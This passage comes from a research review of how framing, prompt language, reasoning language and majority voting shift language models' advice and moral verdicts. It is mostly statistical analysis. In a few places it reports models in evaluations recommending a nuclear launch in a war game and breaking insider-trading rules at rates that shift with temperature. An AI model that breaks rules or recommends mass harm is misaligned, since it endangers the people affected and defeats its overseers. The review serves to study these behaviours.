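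Payne also gave o3 and GPT-4o the choices in purely mathematical form, and both answered in every case that the options were equivalent. In its printed solutions, o3 treats twice the gain as exactly twice as good, which makes it neutral about risk, and without a story it has no other reason to prefer one option.

### Advice on high-stakes decisions

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* is the most direct challenge to the idea that reasoning models are immune to framing. Zhang, Cui and colleagues wrote 240 scenarios about health care, finance, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. In one, a user is considering a treatment for a chronic condition and asks what to do. The gain version gives a 60% chance that the treatment will lead to a positive outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. Unlike reversed payoffs, these are two descriptions of the same odds.

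Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to risky choices with success rates from 20% to 80%. The gain or loss wording changed 32.4% of answers, but it reversed a yes or no in only 0.6% of cases.

| Model | Answer changed | Changed between yes and no | Type of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% | Not reasoning-trained |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% | Reasoning-trained |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% | Reasoning-trained |
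| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% | Not reasoning-trained |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% | Adjustable thinking |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% | Adjustable thinking |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% | Wrote a visible reasoning trace |

GPT-5 changed its answer slightly more often than GPT-4.1-mini, an older model without reasoning training. The wording changed about a third of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers here, even though that model belongs to the group that Ge and colleagues found insensitive to framing.

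It is unclear how much the models reasoned. The paper's list of settings includes the temperature and the maximum length of each answer, but no reasoning setting. It mentions a long reasoning trace only for Qwen3-VL, and the researchers raised that model's limit from 1,500 tokens to 8,192 because of it. Qwen3-VL had the lowest rate of change, but Claude's was almost as low, and the researchers did not run any model with reasoning both on and off. The results show that reasoning-trained models can be sensitive to framing, but they don't show whether reasoning increases or reduces that sensitivity.

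Answers changed with the wording more often than chance would explain. In a follow-up with GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated answers to the same conversational prompt differed 7.1% of the time, while answers to gain and loss versions differed 34.3% of the time. When answers changed in the main experiment, loss wording nearly always made the advice less favourable. In 1,301 cases, a model went from uncertain under gain wording to no under loss wording, and in another 681 it went from yes to uncertain. Together these make up 92% of all changes.

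Some of this caution may be reasonable. A user who mentions the chance that a treatment will fail may be worried about it, and an adviser could take that into account. Zhang and colleagues accept that variation can be justified when a prompt includes too little about the user's preferences. But the stated odds are the same under both wordings, and a user who copied the failure rate from a leaflet would get more cautious advice for no good reason.

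### Putting the odds in a standard form

The follow-up also tested two remedies on 32 of the scenarios. The first, which the researchers call probability canonicalization, rewrites the prompt so that it always states both a 60% probability of a positive outcome and a 40% probability of none. The second keeps the gain or loss wording and tells the model to identify both probabilities before giving advice.

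| Prompt | Answers that changed between gain and loss versions |
|---|---|
| Conversational wording | 34.2% |
| Conversational wording with the instruction | 22.8% |
| Both probabilities stated in the prompt | 6.7% |

The large effect of canonicalization follows almost directly from the method, which rewrites the gain and loss versions as the same sentence and so makes the two prompts identical. The remaining 6.7% is close to the rate at which models gave different answers to a repeated prompt. The method is useful in practice because a program can rewrite a user's odds before they reach the model, but it does not make the model itself less sensitive to framing.

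The instruction is closer to explicit reasoning, since the model has to do the restating itself. It achieved only about two-fifths of the reduction, even though subtracting 60 from 100 is trivial for these models. The answer format may be one reason. It put the recommendation first and the explanation last, so a model with thinking off had nowhere to write down the second probability before it answered. A version that let the model restate the odds first would be a better test of reasoning.

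The standard form is itself a wording, and because it lists the favourable outcome first, it may bias the advice in the same direction for every user.

For moral questions, the method could cover outcomes but not much else. A prompt can say both that 200 people will live and that 400 will die. No similar rule exists for choosing between "kill the leader" and "stop the leader", because either verb may already favour a verdict.

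### Why the results disagree

The findings may conflict because a model can use calculation to choose between the money gambles but not to answer the requests for advice. In every pair of gambles that Ge and colleagues used, one option has a higher expected payoff. The user considering a treatment gives the odds of success but not how much it would help or how bad failure would be, so the model can't calculate an expected value. It can in the disease problem, but the options have the same expected value.

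Another result from the money gambles fits this account. When the researchers replaced the stated probabilities with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs, all the models matched the payoff maximiser less closely. The change was moderate for the leading reasoning models and much larger for most of the open ones. A model can still estimate the odds from a list, but this takes more work and the estimate may be less certain. A short list can also misrepresent the true odds, so some departures from the maximiser may have been reasonable.

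The "uncertain" option probably also explains part of the difference. A small shift in a model's leaning can change its answer from "no" to "uncertain", but may not change its answer when it must choose between two gambles. In an extreme example from *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, loss wording on the original disease problem raised the probability that the decision model Jev assigned to the gamble by 34 points on average, but Jev still chose the certain option 97% of the time, down from 100%.

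For the same reason, 0.6% is a poor estimate of how often framing would reverse a forced verdict. Some models that were uncertain under gain wording might have answered yes if required to choose, and then no under loss wording. An extra category can increase the number of changes, but it does not explain why 92% of them made the advice less favourable.

Giving advice also differs from choosing, because an adviser has reason to be careful with someone else's health or savings, and an expression of doubt may be a signal to slow down. But advice cannot be the whole explanation, because Chandramouli and Gernand asked models to make the choice themselves and still found large gaps. Those models were not reasoning, so it is unclear whether a reasoning model would show the same gaps.

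The explanation based on calculation has the most support, but no experiment here changed only whether the sum had a winner.

### From gambles to moral questions

Few of these results concern the lives of other people, and those that do come from models answering without reasoning.

| Study | What was at stake | Reasoning compared with less or none? |
|---|---|---|
| Chandramouli and Gernand | Lives in one problem of four; money, equipment and forest in the others | No |
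| Ge and colleagues | Money | Yes, between models |
| Tak and colleagues | Mainly money | Yes |
| Payne | Territory, trade, business, careers and sport | Yes, including one model with thinking on and off |
| Zhang and colleagues | The user's health in a quarter of scenarios; money, careers and legal rights in the rest | No |

None of the studies includes a case where a good outcome conflicts with a duty, such as the duty not to kill. The health scenarios are about what is prudent for the user, not what one person owes another.

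The findings on gambles may still apply to moral questions that a model treats as arithmetic. If a model decides that only the number of survivors matters, it can compare five deaths with one as easily as $4,000 with $3,500. This would fit the finding that reasoning-trained models nearly always pulled the lever in the trolley problem but varied on the footbridge, where the numbers are the same but there is a strong objection to pushing someone. A consistent verdict reached by counting could still be wrong if more than the number of survivors matters.

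The gamble results give little reason to expect that reasoning will reduce the effect of wording when the considerations are evenly balanced or have no common unit. In Huang's study, too, reasoning did not reduce the answer word's estimated effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 in an exact tie.

The disease problem would allow a direct test. Researchers could give one model both wordings, with reasoning on and off, first with 200 certain survivors and then with 250, while keeping the gamble the same. If reasoning helps only by calculating the expected number of survivors, it should remove the framing effect with 250 certain survivors but not with 200, where the two programmes are tied.

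## The language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning

Translating a dilemma can change people's verdicts even when they understand both versions. Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, gave the footbridge dilemma to 725 native speakers of Spanish or English, either in their own language or in the other one. In their native language, 18% would push the man, compared with 44% in the foreign one. English speakers were more willing to push in Spanish, and Spanish speakers in English, so the culture behind a language doesn't explain the shift. On the trolley problem, about 80% would sacrifice the one man in either language. Costa and colleagues think that a foreign language weakens people's emotional reaction. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found the same pattern but concluded that a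 foreign language makes moral and social norms harder to call to mind.

A language model can read a dilemma in one language and reason about it in another, and either language could change the verdict.

### Step-by-step reasoning in six languages

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues told 13 open models to reason step by step before judging, in English, Spanish, Chinese, Russian, Arabic or Hindi. One of their benchmarks has 194 dilemmas per language with answers from native speakers, so a bad translation can't explain a low score. The table shows weighted F1, which measures from 0 to 1 how well a model's verdicts match the native speakers' majority answers.

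| | English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 models | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Gemma4-26B | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Individual models varied widely around the average. Llama-3.3-70B did about equally well in every language, while Gemma4-26B scored 0.13 in Arabic and Hindi. Random guessing would score about 0.5, so a score of 0.13 probably doesn't reflect a different moral outlook. A model could score that low by giving nearly every dilemma the same answer, or by often failing to give a usable answer, if the scoring counts those as errors.

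Accuracy gaps between languages also don't measure inconsistency. A model that gives identical verdicts in two languages can score differently in each if the human answers it is scored against differ. A model that is right 75% of the time in both languages can still contradict itself on half the dilemmas if it gets different ones wrong in each language.

Farid and colleagues therefore also counted how often a model's verdicts differed between two languages. On benchmarks translated from English, English verdicts differed from Spanish ones 18% of the time, Russian ones 20% and Chinese ones 21%. On the dilemmas with native answers, English, Spanish and Russian verdicts differed only 9 to 13% of the time, even though the F1 score fell from 0.75 in English to 0.57 in Russian. Some of this disagreement may be random, because the study doesn't report how often a verdict changes when the same dilemma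 is repeated in the same language.

The models' reasons varied less than their verdicts. When another model rated Qwen3.5-27B's explanations, utilitarian thinking was the strongest influence in every language except Hindi, where duties had the most influence.

These results show that step-by-step reasoning does not make verdicts independent of language. Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, had already found differences between languages in ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Farid and colleagues did not test the models without reasoning, so it is unclear whether reasoning made the differences they found larger or smaller. They also told the models to reason in the language of the dilemma, so the effect of the dilemma's language cannot be separated from the effect of the language used for reasoning.

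### Four combinations of languages

A model that isn't told which language to reason in may not use the language of the prompt. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) describes Claude reasoning partly in Russian about questions written in Kazakh. To separate the effects of the two languages, an experimenter has to control both, as Li, Kang and De Bie did for English and Chinese in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026).

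| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| **Dilemma in English** | English throughout | Mixed |
| **Dilemma in Chinese** | Mixed | Chinese throughout |

Two cells in the same row differ only in the reasoning language, and two in the same column differ only in the input language. An ordinary test compares "English throughout" with "Chinese throughout", which differ in both.

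The study used 847 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole and 1,048 dilemmas from a Chinese benchmark that were rewritten as first-person posts in the same style. Language models translated each set into the other language. Each tested model had to decide whether the poster had acted wrongly. Nine reasoning models completed all four combinations of dilemma language and reasoning language. Another four ran only with the dilemma and the reasoning in the same language, two of them because they did not reason in Chinese even when told to.

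Li and colleagues calculated how often each model blamed the poster in each cell. They measured the effect of the reasoning language as the absolute difference within each row, averaged over the two rows, and measured the effect of the input language the same way using columns. On the Reddit posts, changing the reasoning language shifted the rate of blame by an average of 7.2 percentage points, and changing the input language shifted it by 3.5. On the Chinese dilemmas, the figures were 6.9 and 3.3. The paper's rates for individual models give somewhat different averages, so the two-to-one ratio is only approximate, but the reasoning language still has the larger effect on both sets.

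A few models account for most of the difference. The next table comes from a repeat of the experiment on the Reddit posts, with eight of the models and translations by Google Translate.

| Model | Effect of reasoning language, points | Effect of input language, points |
|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | 27.9 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.4 | 2.8 |
| Nemotron Nano | 7.7 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
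| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Grok 4 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Average | 7.8 | 3.3 |

In the last five models, the two effects are about the same size. Without Ernie, the averages would be 4.9 and 2.9 points.

### Similar numbers of flips, different directions

It would be easy to conclude that changing the reasoning language flips twice as many verdicts as changing the input language, but it doesn't, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the rate of blame. Suppose a model judges 100 dilemmas:

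| Change | From blame to no blame | From no blame to blame | Total flips | Net change in blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input language | 10 | 8 | 18 | −2 points |
| Reasoning language | 13 | 5 | 18 | −8 points |

Both changes flip 18 verdicts, but the reasoning language has four times the effect on the rate of blame.

The real results are similar. On the Reddit posts, changing the input language flipped an average of 18.3% of verdicts, and changing the reasoning language flipped 17.8%. On the Chinese dilemmas, changing the input language flipped slightly more verdicts than changing the reasoning language, 16.1% against 13.1%. Even for Ernie, the two flip rates on the Reddit posts were close, at 28.0% and 32.1%, although changing the reasoning language moved its rate of blame by more than 20 points. A shift that large would require about 26 of every 32 flips to go in the same direction.

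When eight of the models reasoned about the Reddit posts in Chinese instead of English, the verdicts that changed usually became more lenient, with 67.9% going from blame to no blame. Translating the dilemma also changed many verdicts, but it made some models more lenient and others harsher.

The relevant figure depends on the purpose. A user asking in Chinese instead of English about a single quarrel cares whether the verdict flips, and for them the input language matters as much as the reasoning language. A company screening thousands of complaints would also want to know whether the model excuses more people in one language.

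The flip rates are also harder to interpret, because Li and colleagues ran each combination only once and don't report how often verdicts flip when the same prompt is rerun. Random flips raise both flip rates and make them look more alike than they are, but they affect the change in the rate of blame much less.

### Compliance, translation, length and persona

Telling a model to reason in another language may change more than the language it uses, and models do not always follow the instruction. Li and colleagues considered four other explanations for their result.

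The models nearly always reasoned in Chinese when told to, but some kept using Chinese when a Chinese dilemma came with an instruction to reason in English. Ernie followed that instruction 37% of the time on the Reddit posts and never on the Chinese dilemmas. In the six models that complied more than 90% of the time, the language of the reasoning still had a larger effect than the language of the dilemma (5.2 points against 3.5), but by a smaller margin.

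In the three models that complied less, the apparent effect of reasoning language was 10.7 points. This is odd because a model that reasons in Chinese under both instructions should show no effect of reasoning language on Chinese dilemmas. These models may be very sensitive to reasoning language on English dilemmas, where they did comply. Or the instruction may change the verdict even when the model does not reason in the requested language. Excluding the models that complied less would not show which explanation is right, since they may differ from the others in other ways too. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that researchers cannot treat the language a model actually used as randomly assigned.

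Translation errors cannot explain the effect of reasoning language, because the model receives the same text whichever language it reasons in. They could explain some of the effect of input language. The translators had instructions to adapt the posts culturally where appropriate, so YouTube clips became videos on the Chinese app Xiaohongshu and a text message became a WeChat message. A model could therefore treat the people in the Chinese version as living in China. When Google Translate was used instead, the reasoning language still had about twice the effect of the input language, but the average drop in blame between "English throughout" and "Chinese throughout" shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6, a difference that could be due to chance.

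The models' Chinese reasoning was also shorter, with about a quarter as many characters as their English reasoning, and lenient verdicts tended to come with shorter explanations. The models may have been more lenient in Chinese because they reasoned less. But the difference in how much they reasoned may be small, since most Chinese words have only one or two characters and even a faithful translation of the English reasoning would be much shorter. Li and colleagues suggest comparing reasoning of similar length and adding a condition with no reasoning, but did neither.

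Role-play is the hardest explanation to rule out. The instruction "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese" assigned the models an identity as well as a language. In a small follow-up, Li and colleagues told three models to answer in Chinese but apply the moral standards they would use in English. The table shows how often their verdicts differed from those under a standard English prompt.

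| Model | Chinese speaker persona | Chinese with English standards |
|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | 50.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 28.6% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5% | 7.7% |

The test used only 30 dilemmas, so these reductions amount to about four verdicts for Ernie and one each for Qwen and Claude. Chance could easily explain them, and some of the remaining differences might appear if the English prompt were repeated. The follow-up therefore cannot show how much of the effect comes from the persona.

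Another check was whether verdicts change because the reasoning does. In pairs of responses to the same text, one reasoned in English and the other in Chinese, the verdicts differed 19.3% of the time. In the quarter of pairs with the most similar reasoning, they still differed 14.5% of the time. The rate fell to 2.9% when the final explanations were also very similar, but this result is partly circular, because the models gave the verdict before the explanation, and an explanation of why someone is to blame will naturally differ from one of why they are not. The small drop from 19.3% to 14.5% suggests that many verdicts change without an obvious difference in the reasoning, though the similarity score may miss a small step that decides the case.

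### The same design with a nuclear strike

A second experiment does not use the native-speaker persona. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had models advise a fictional country in a war game. The country is already winning and would win without a nuclear launch, though a launch would guarantee victory. Its opponent cannot retaliate. The prompt does not mention morality or civilians. Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write all its analysis in English or Japanese and ran each combination 30 times.

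| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt in English** | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| **Prompt in Japanese** | 80% launched | 7% launched |

Switching the reasoning to Japanese lowered the launch rate by 56 points with the English prompt and 73 with the Japanese one. Switching the prompt to Japanese lowered it by 13 points with English reasoning and 30 with Japanese reasoning. As in the English-Chinese experiment, the reasoning language had a larger effect than the prompt language.

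The instruction itself had a large effect. Touchent found that, with the English prompt, the same model launched in 40% of runs without the instruction and in 93% when told to reason in English, which it would probably have done anyway. A request for more explicit analysis thus changed the decision almost as much as a change of language did. Touchent suggests that the instruction made the model treat the choice even more as a problem of strategy.

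The written reasoning fits that account. In the English runs without the instruction, the model launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral words such as "civilians" or "ethical", and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. Moral words appeared in 80% of Japanese runs, compared with 43% of English runs. Touchent compiled the word lists after reading the responses, so these figures describe the data but don't test the explanation.

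All four cells of the table come from one model and one scenario, and Japanese may be a special case when the dilemma is about nuclear weapons. In the main experiment, which did not control the reasoning language, five of the nine models showed no effect of language. Four of those five launched in nearly every run, which left little room for a difference between languages.

### Mistakes or local norms?

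Societies differ on what a son owes his parents or a host owes guests. A model's verdict may therefore sometimes change with the language because the model is applying the norms it predicts the user holds. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, favour such adaptation. They argue that a directly translated story about Thanksgiving imports American assumptions into Korean or Hindi, and that reasoning in the user's language lets the user check it. Li and colleagues take no side, noting that consistency is a safety requirement in some settings and local adaptation is appropriate in others.

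One of their examples shows how adaptation can go wrong. A couple who have lost their home to medical debts move in with the wife's sister, whose husband objects when the couple shower together. When everything was in English, a model blamed the sister for asking them to stop. When everything was in Chinese, it sided with her, partly on the grounds that shared bathing can be awkward in Chinese families. Nothing in the original post suggests that the family is Chinese, and the language of a question is much weaker evidence about the people in the story than about the person asking.

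If adaptation explained the shifts in general, a model's verdicts should move closer to those of Chinese speakers when it works in Chinese. On the Chinese dilemmas, human respondents blamed the poster half the time. The 13 models blamed the poster in about 33% of cases when everything was in English and 29% when everything was in Chinese, so they were further from the human rate in Chinese. This is only rough evidence, because Li and colleagues derived the human verdicts from multiple-choice answers, and an overall rate doesn't show which individual verdicts moved closer to the human ones.

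Farid and colleagues also found little sign of adaptation. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, none of the moral values that native speakers associated with a dilemma reliably predicted the models' choices. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) reports that prompting in Chinese or English did not consistently bring out the style of thinking associated with each culture.

The human foreign-language effect is not a good explanation either. If Chinese is closer to a native language for models from Chinese developers, using it should affect their verdicts less than those of other models. On the Reddit posts, four of the five models from Chinese developers blamed the poster 12 to 24 points less often with Chinese throughout, while none of the other eight models changed by more than 10 points in either direction. This is the opposite of what the comparison with bilingual people would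 predict, although a developer's nationality is only a rough guide to the languages in a model's training data.

Researchers could separate adaptation from error by stating which country the people in a dilemma live in and varying it independently of the language. A verdict that changes with the country may reflect local norms, but a change when only the language varies is a presentation effect.

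Developers could also make a model reason in one language for all users. This would remove the shifts that come from the reasoning language, but it has drawbacks. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) cites earlier work in which making models reason in the user's language lowered accuracy on reasoning-heavy tasks but raised it on culturally grounded ones, and a moral dilemma can be both kinds of task. A single reasoning language would also leave many users unable to read the reasoning, and the model's verdicts could still change with the language of the question.

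## Repeated sampling and majority voting

Li and colleagues ran each combination of languages only once, so some of the flips they counted may have been random. Asking the same question many times and taking the most common verdict removes this random variation, but it can make the effect of wording larger.

When a model answers at once, the chance of a "yes" is simply the probability it gives to that word. When it reasons first, the randomness enters earlier. Each run produces a different argument, and by the end of the argument the verdict is often nearly settled. The chance of a "yes" is then an average over all the arguments the model might write:

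P(yes) = the sum over arguments r of P(r) × P(yes | r)

Suppose that a model answering immediately agrees to kill the gang's leader 95% of the time. With reasoning, 60% of its arguments start from the number of hostages and end in "yes", while 40% start from the duty not to kill and end in "no". Two runs would then disagree 48% of the time, up from 9.5%. Another model might split 60 to 40 when it answers immediately but always reason from the number of hostages, so that all its runs with reasoning would give the same answer.

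### The spread with reasoning on and off

Both patterns appear in the experiments. Huang found that thinking made two open models about twice as decisive, while Won and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5's choices became less one-sided with thinking.

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, the models' verdicts rarely varied between repeats, but the ethical theory they named as the basis varied on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode. The published range does not separate thinking on from thinking off. Madur released the raw responses, so anyone could compare the two modes without querying the models again.

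The most careful measurements come from mathematics and science. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, put each question eight times to two sizes of Qwen3, with thinking on and off. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the smaller model gave 522 distinct answers without thinking and 339 with it. On four-option science questions, two of its wrong answers to the same question matched 65% of the time without thinking and 77% with it. Wrong answers were more alike with thinking in all ten comparisons, and in all nine comparisons limited to problems that the model often got wrong in both modes.

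More reasoning does not always make a model's answers more consistent. Althoubi cites Ghosal and colleagues' finding that forcing a model to reason past its natural stopping point made its answers more varied and less accurate. Moral arguments may also converge less than mathematical ones, because defensible moral arguments can lead to different verdicts.

Lowering the temperature also makes repeated answers vary less, but it does not make a model much less dependent on its prompt. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how much moral ratings varied between repeats and between personas assigned in the prompt. In five OpenAI models, agreement between repeats fell quickly as the temperature rose, while the persona's influence changed more moderately.

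The choice of temperature can also change the typical verdict. In Libert and colleagues' insider-trading test, changing the temperature shifted one model's rate of breaking the rules by up to 48 percentage points. At a fixed temperature, the rate varied by 3 to 10 points across six runs of 300 answers each, and lowering the temperature did not reduce this variation. Sampling error may explain the variation. If the true rate is 50%, the highest and lowest of six such runs will differ by about 7 points on average.

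### Varied answers as a warning sign

van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested whether a model's consistency on an unedited Reddit post predicts whether its verdict will flip when the post is edited. They asked four models about 200 posts 15 times each, at a temperature of 0.4, and calculated the normalised entropy of the verdicts:

NE = −(1 / log 5) × the sum over verdicts k of p_k log p_k

Here p_k is the share of answers that gave verdict k, and 5 is the number of possible verdicts. The score is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they are spread evenly over the five verdicts. The table shows examples with two verdicts.

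| Split of 15 answers | Normalised entropy | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 14 to 1 | 0.15 | 12% |
| 10 to 5 | 0.40 | 44% |
| 8 to 7 | 0.43 | 50% |

The average was 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.093 for Qwen2.5 and 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. Even DeepSeek's average is about what a single dissenting answer would produce.

The paper's abstract reports correlations of 0.37 to 0.71 between consistency and flip rates, depending on the model. Its results section gives lower figures, from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. For the lower figures, the researchers calculated entropy from runs 2 to 15 and counted flips against run 1, which prevents an unusual verdict in run 1 from raising both measures. The higher figures may come from an analysis that didn't separate the runs this way, so the lower ones are safer to rely on. A correlation of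 0.49 accounts for about a quarter of the variation in flip rates, and one of 0.23 for only about 5%. GPT-4.1's answers varied so little that there were few differences for entropy to predict.

Even these correlations are partly due to chance. In the fitted curves, the probability of a flip rose from 15–25% at an entropy of 0.05 to 35–55% at an entropy of 0.4. But at 0.4, two answers to an unchanged post would differ roughly 34–44% of the time, depending on how the answers were split, so most flips in the least certain cases could have happened without any edit. At 0.05, repeated answers would differ only about 3% of the time, so the edits probably caused most of the flips there.

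Entropy is still a useful warning that a single verdict is unreliable. It does not show that wording has more influence on uncertain cases, because a moderate shift near 50% hardly changes the flip rate. Comparing choice rates across wordings would be a better test. van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not measure entropy in their reasoning models, so whether it predicts flips in those models is also unknown.

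### Voting when there is an answer key

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google introduced self-consistency voting in 2022, mainly for arithmetic and other reasoning problems. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a vote over 40 reasoned answers raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on school arithmetic problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. *LLM Post-Training* (2025) justifies voting on the grounds that if a problem has one correct answer, different valid lines of reasoning should reach it.

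Wrong answers often differ from one another. If they are all different, the correct answer can win the vote even when the model gives it only 30% of the time. On a yes/no question, all wrong answers are the same, so a verdict that the model gives 30% of the time will nearly always lose.

Voting can lower accuracy even on questions with known correct answers. In *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025), accuracy on a set of olympiad problems fell once the vote included more than 15 answers, because the wrong answer "2" increasingly dominated on one problem. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared votes over 64 answers with single answers on hard science questions, and reports that voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for another.

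A large majority can also reflect the format of the question. Althoubi cites an experiment by Ding in which shuffling the options cut the accuracy of majority votes from 50% to 29%, so some of the votes had agreed on a position in the list. Weighting the votes by the model's confidence does not solve the problem. Althoubi tested seven such methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none reliably beat a plain majority.

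Researchers could identify these failures because they knew the right answers. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes majority voting as a way to estimate the model's own distribution of answers and return the most likely one. For a moral dilemma without an answer key, a vote therefore only estimates which answer the model is most likely to give. That distribution also depends on the prompt, so a different wording can change which answer wins.

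A vote of 25 to 0 among samples from one model shows that the model answers consistently, which is different from 25 judges agreeing. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a study of how people and models interpret words such as "only", found that repeated answers from one model were highly consistent even at a temperature of 1. The study treats the remaining variation as noise around a single judgment, whereas people's answers differ because they interpret a sentence differently.

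### Voting on two wordings

Suppose a model says "yes" to a dilemma with probability p, and an application takes the majority of 25 independent answers. The probability that the majority says "yes" is:

P(majority yes) = the sum from k = 13 to 25 of C(25, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁻ᵏ

C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 25 answers are "yes". The probability of a "yes" majority is about 85% if p is 60%, and about 15% if p is 40%. The table shows how voting changes the gap between two wordings.

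| "Yes" to each wording | Gap, one answer | Gap, majority of 5 | Gap, majority of 25 | Gap, majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 20 points | 37 points | 69 points | 96 points |
| 55% and 45% | 10 points | 19 points | 39 points | 69 points |
| 90% and 70% | 20 points | 15 points | 2 points | 0 points |

Majority voting over repeated samples reduces random variation in a model's verdicts but doesn't remove systematic bias. It pushes the rate at which the model gives a particular verdict further from 50%, so the gap between two wordings closes when both favour the same verdict and widens when they favour opposite ones.

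In the first row, two people who use the same wording get different verdicts 48% of the time without voting and 26% with a majority of 25 samples, but for two people who use different wordings, voting raises the rate from 52% to 74%. An evaluator who only repeated the same prompt would conclude that voting had made the model more reliable.

In Huang's model, wording shifts the stance θ by m in one direction or the other. With enough votes, the majority vote endorses the act when θ is above −m under one wording and above m under the other, so dilemmas between those two points get opposite verdicts. If the dilemmas are spread evenly from −1 to +1, the share that get opposite verdicts is about |m|. Rough estimates of Claude Haiku 4.5's pull towards the word "no" would put that share at 42% without reasoning and 17% with it.

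Like greater decisiveness, voting leaves the average gap between the wordings at about m but concentrates it in fewer dilemmas. It will therefore look helpful on a benchmark of mostly clear cases and harmful on one of mostly close cases. Reasoning, unlike voting, can reduce m itself.

Majority voting changes little when a model's answers hardly vary between repeats. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, answers differed far more between the gain and loss versions than between repeats, so voting on each version would leave most of that difference in place. Voting would do even less to reduce the largest paraphrase effects that Libert and colleagues found.

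### Tests on moral questions

No published study appears to have directly tested whether majority voting makes moral verdicts more or less sensitive to wording. The closest is *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (2023), which compared the accuracy of a model's first step-by-step answer with that of the majority answer from five on Moral Scenarios, a multiple-choice test with an answer key. But the comparison did not measure whether answers agreed between wordings.

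Sauter and Schirmer provide indirect evidence, since they counted a flip only when the most common of 60 answers changed. Their flip counts therefore measure disagreements that would remain after a vote. A direct test would need only recorded answers to two wordings, with reasoning on and off, because researchers can calculate votes of any size from them.

Other researchers measure moral consistency with entropy instead of votes. *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a score for questions with no correct answer and tests it on paraphrases of 10,000 moral questions. A related score in *SaGE* (2024) compares the rules of thumb that a model gives for different versions of a question. A second model converts each rule into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score combines the similarities between all pairs of rules, and a higher value means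 more consistency.

These scores can detect that a model's principles have changed even when its verdict has not. However, each answer is to a different paraphrase, so a low score could come from the wording or from chance. Separating the two would require several answers to each paraphrase.

The name "self-consistency" can also mislead. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) uses it to mean agreement between a model's answers to three variants of a moral question. By that definition, self-consistency voting would make the model with rates of 60% and 40% less self-consistent.

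### Spreading the calls over several wordings

An application could ask four versions of a question six times each and pool the verdicts, instead of asking one version 24 times. For example, the four versions could combine two opposite questions with two answer orders. The next table compares the two methods for a simple case with two wordings.

| Endorses under wording A | Endorses under wording B | Vote on A alone | Vote on B alone | Pooled vote |
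|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | Usually endorses | Usually rejects | Tied on average |
| 60% | 20% | Usually endorses | Usually rejects | Usually rejects |
| 90% | 70% | Endorses | Endorses | Endorses |

With pooling, the user's choice between the two wordings no longer affects the result, because the application sends both to the model. In the first row, the pooled answers split about evenly, so the application should report that the model gave no clear verdict instead of choosing one.

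The minimum number of calls rises from one to two, or to four if the application also swaps the order. With a fixed total of 24 calls, though, splitting them across wordings leaves the random error about as small as using one wording for all 24. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses a design that could help decide how to divide the calls. It tests each question with ten random seeds in one wording, then with 30 wordings at temperature zero, and compares the spread of answers. If answers vary more across wordings than across seeds, extra wordings will be more useful than extra repeats. When a model refuses to answer, the study marks the spread between seeds as undefined, so that a refusal doesn't count as perfect stability.

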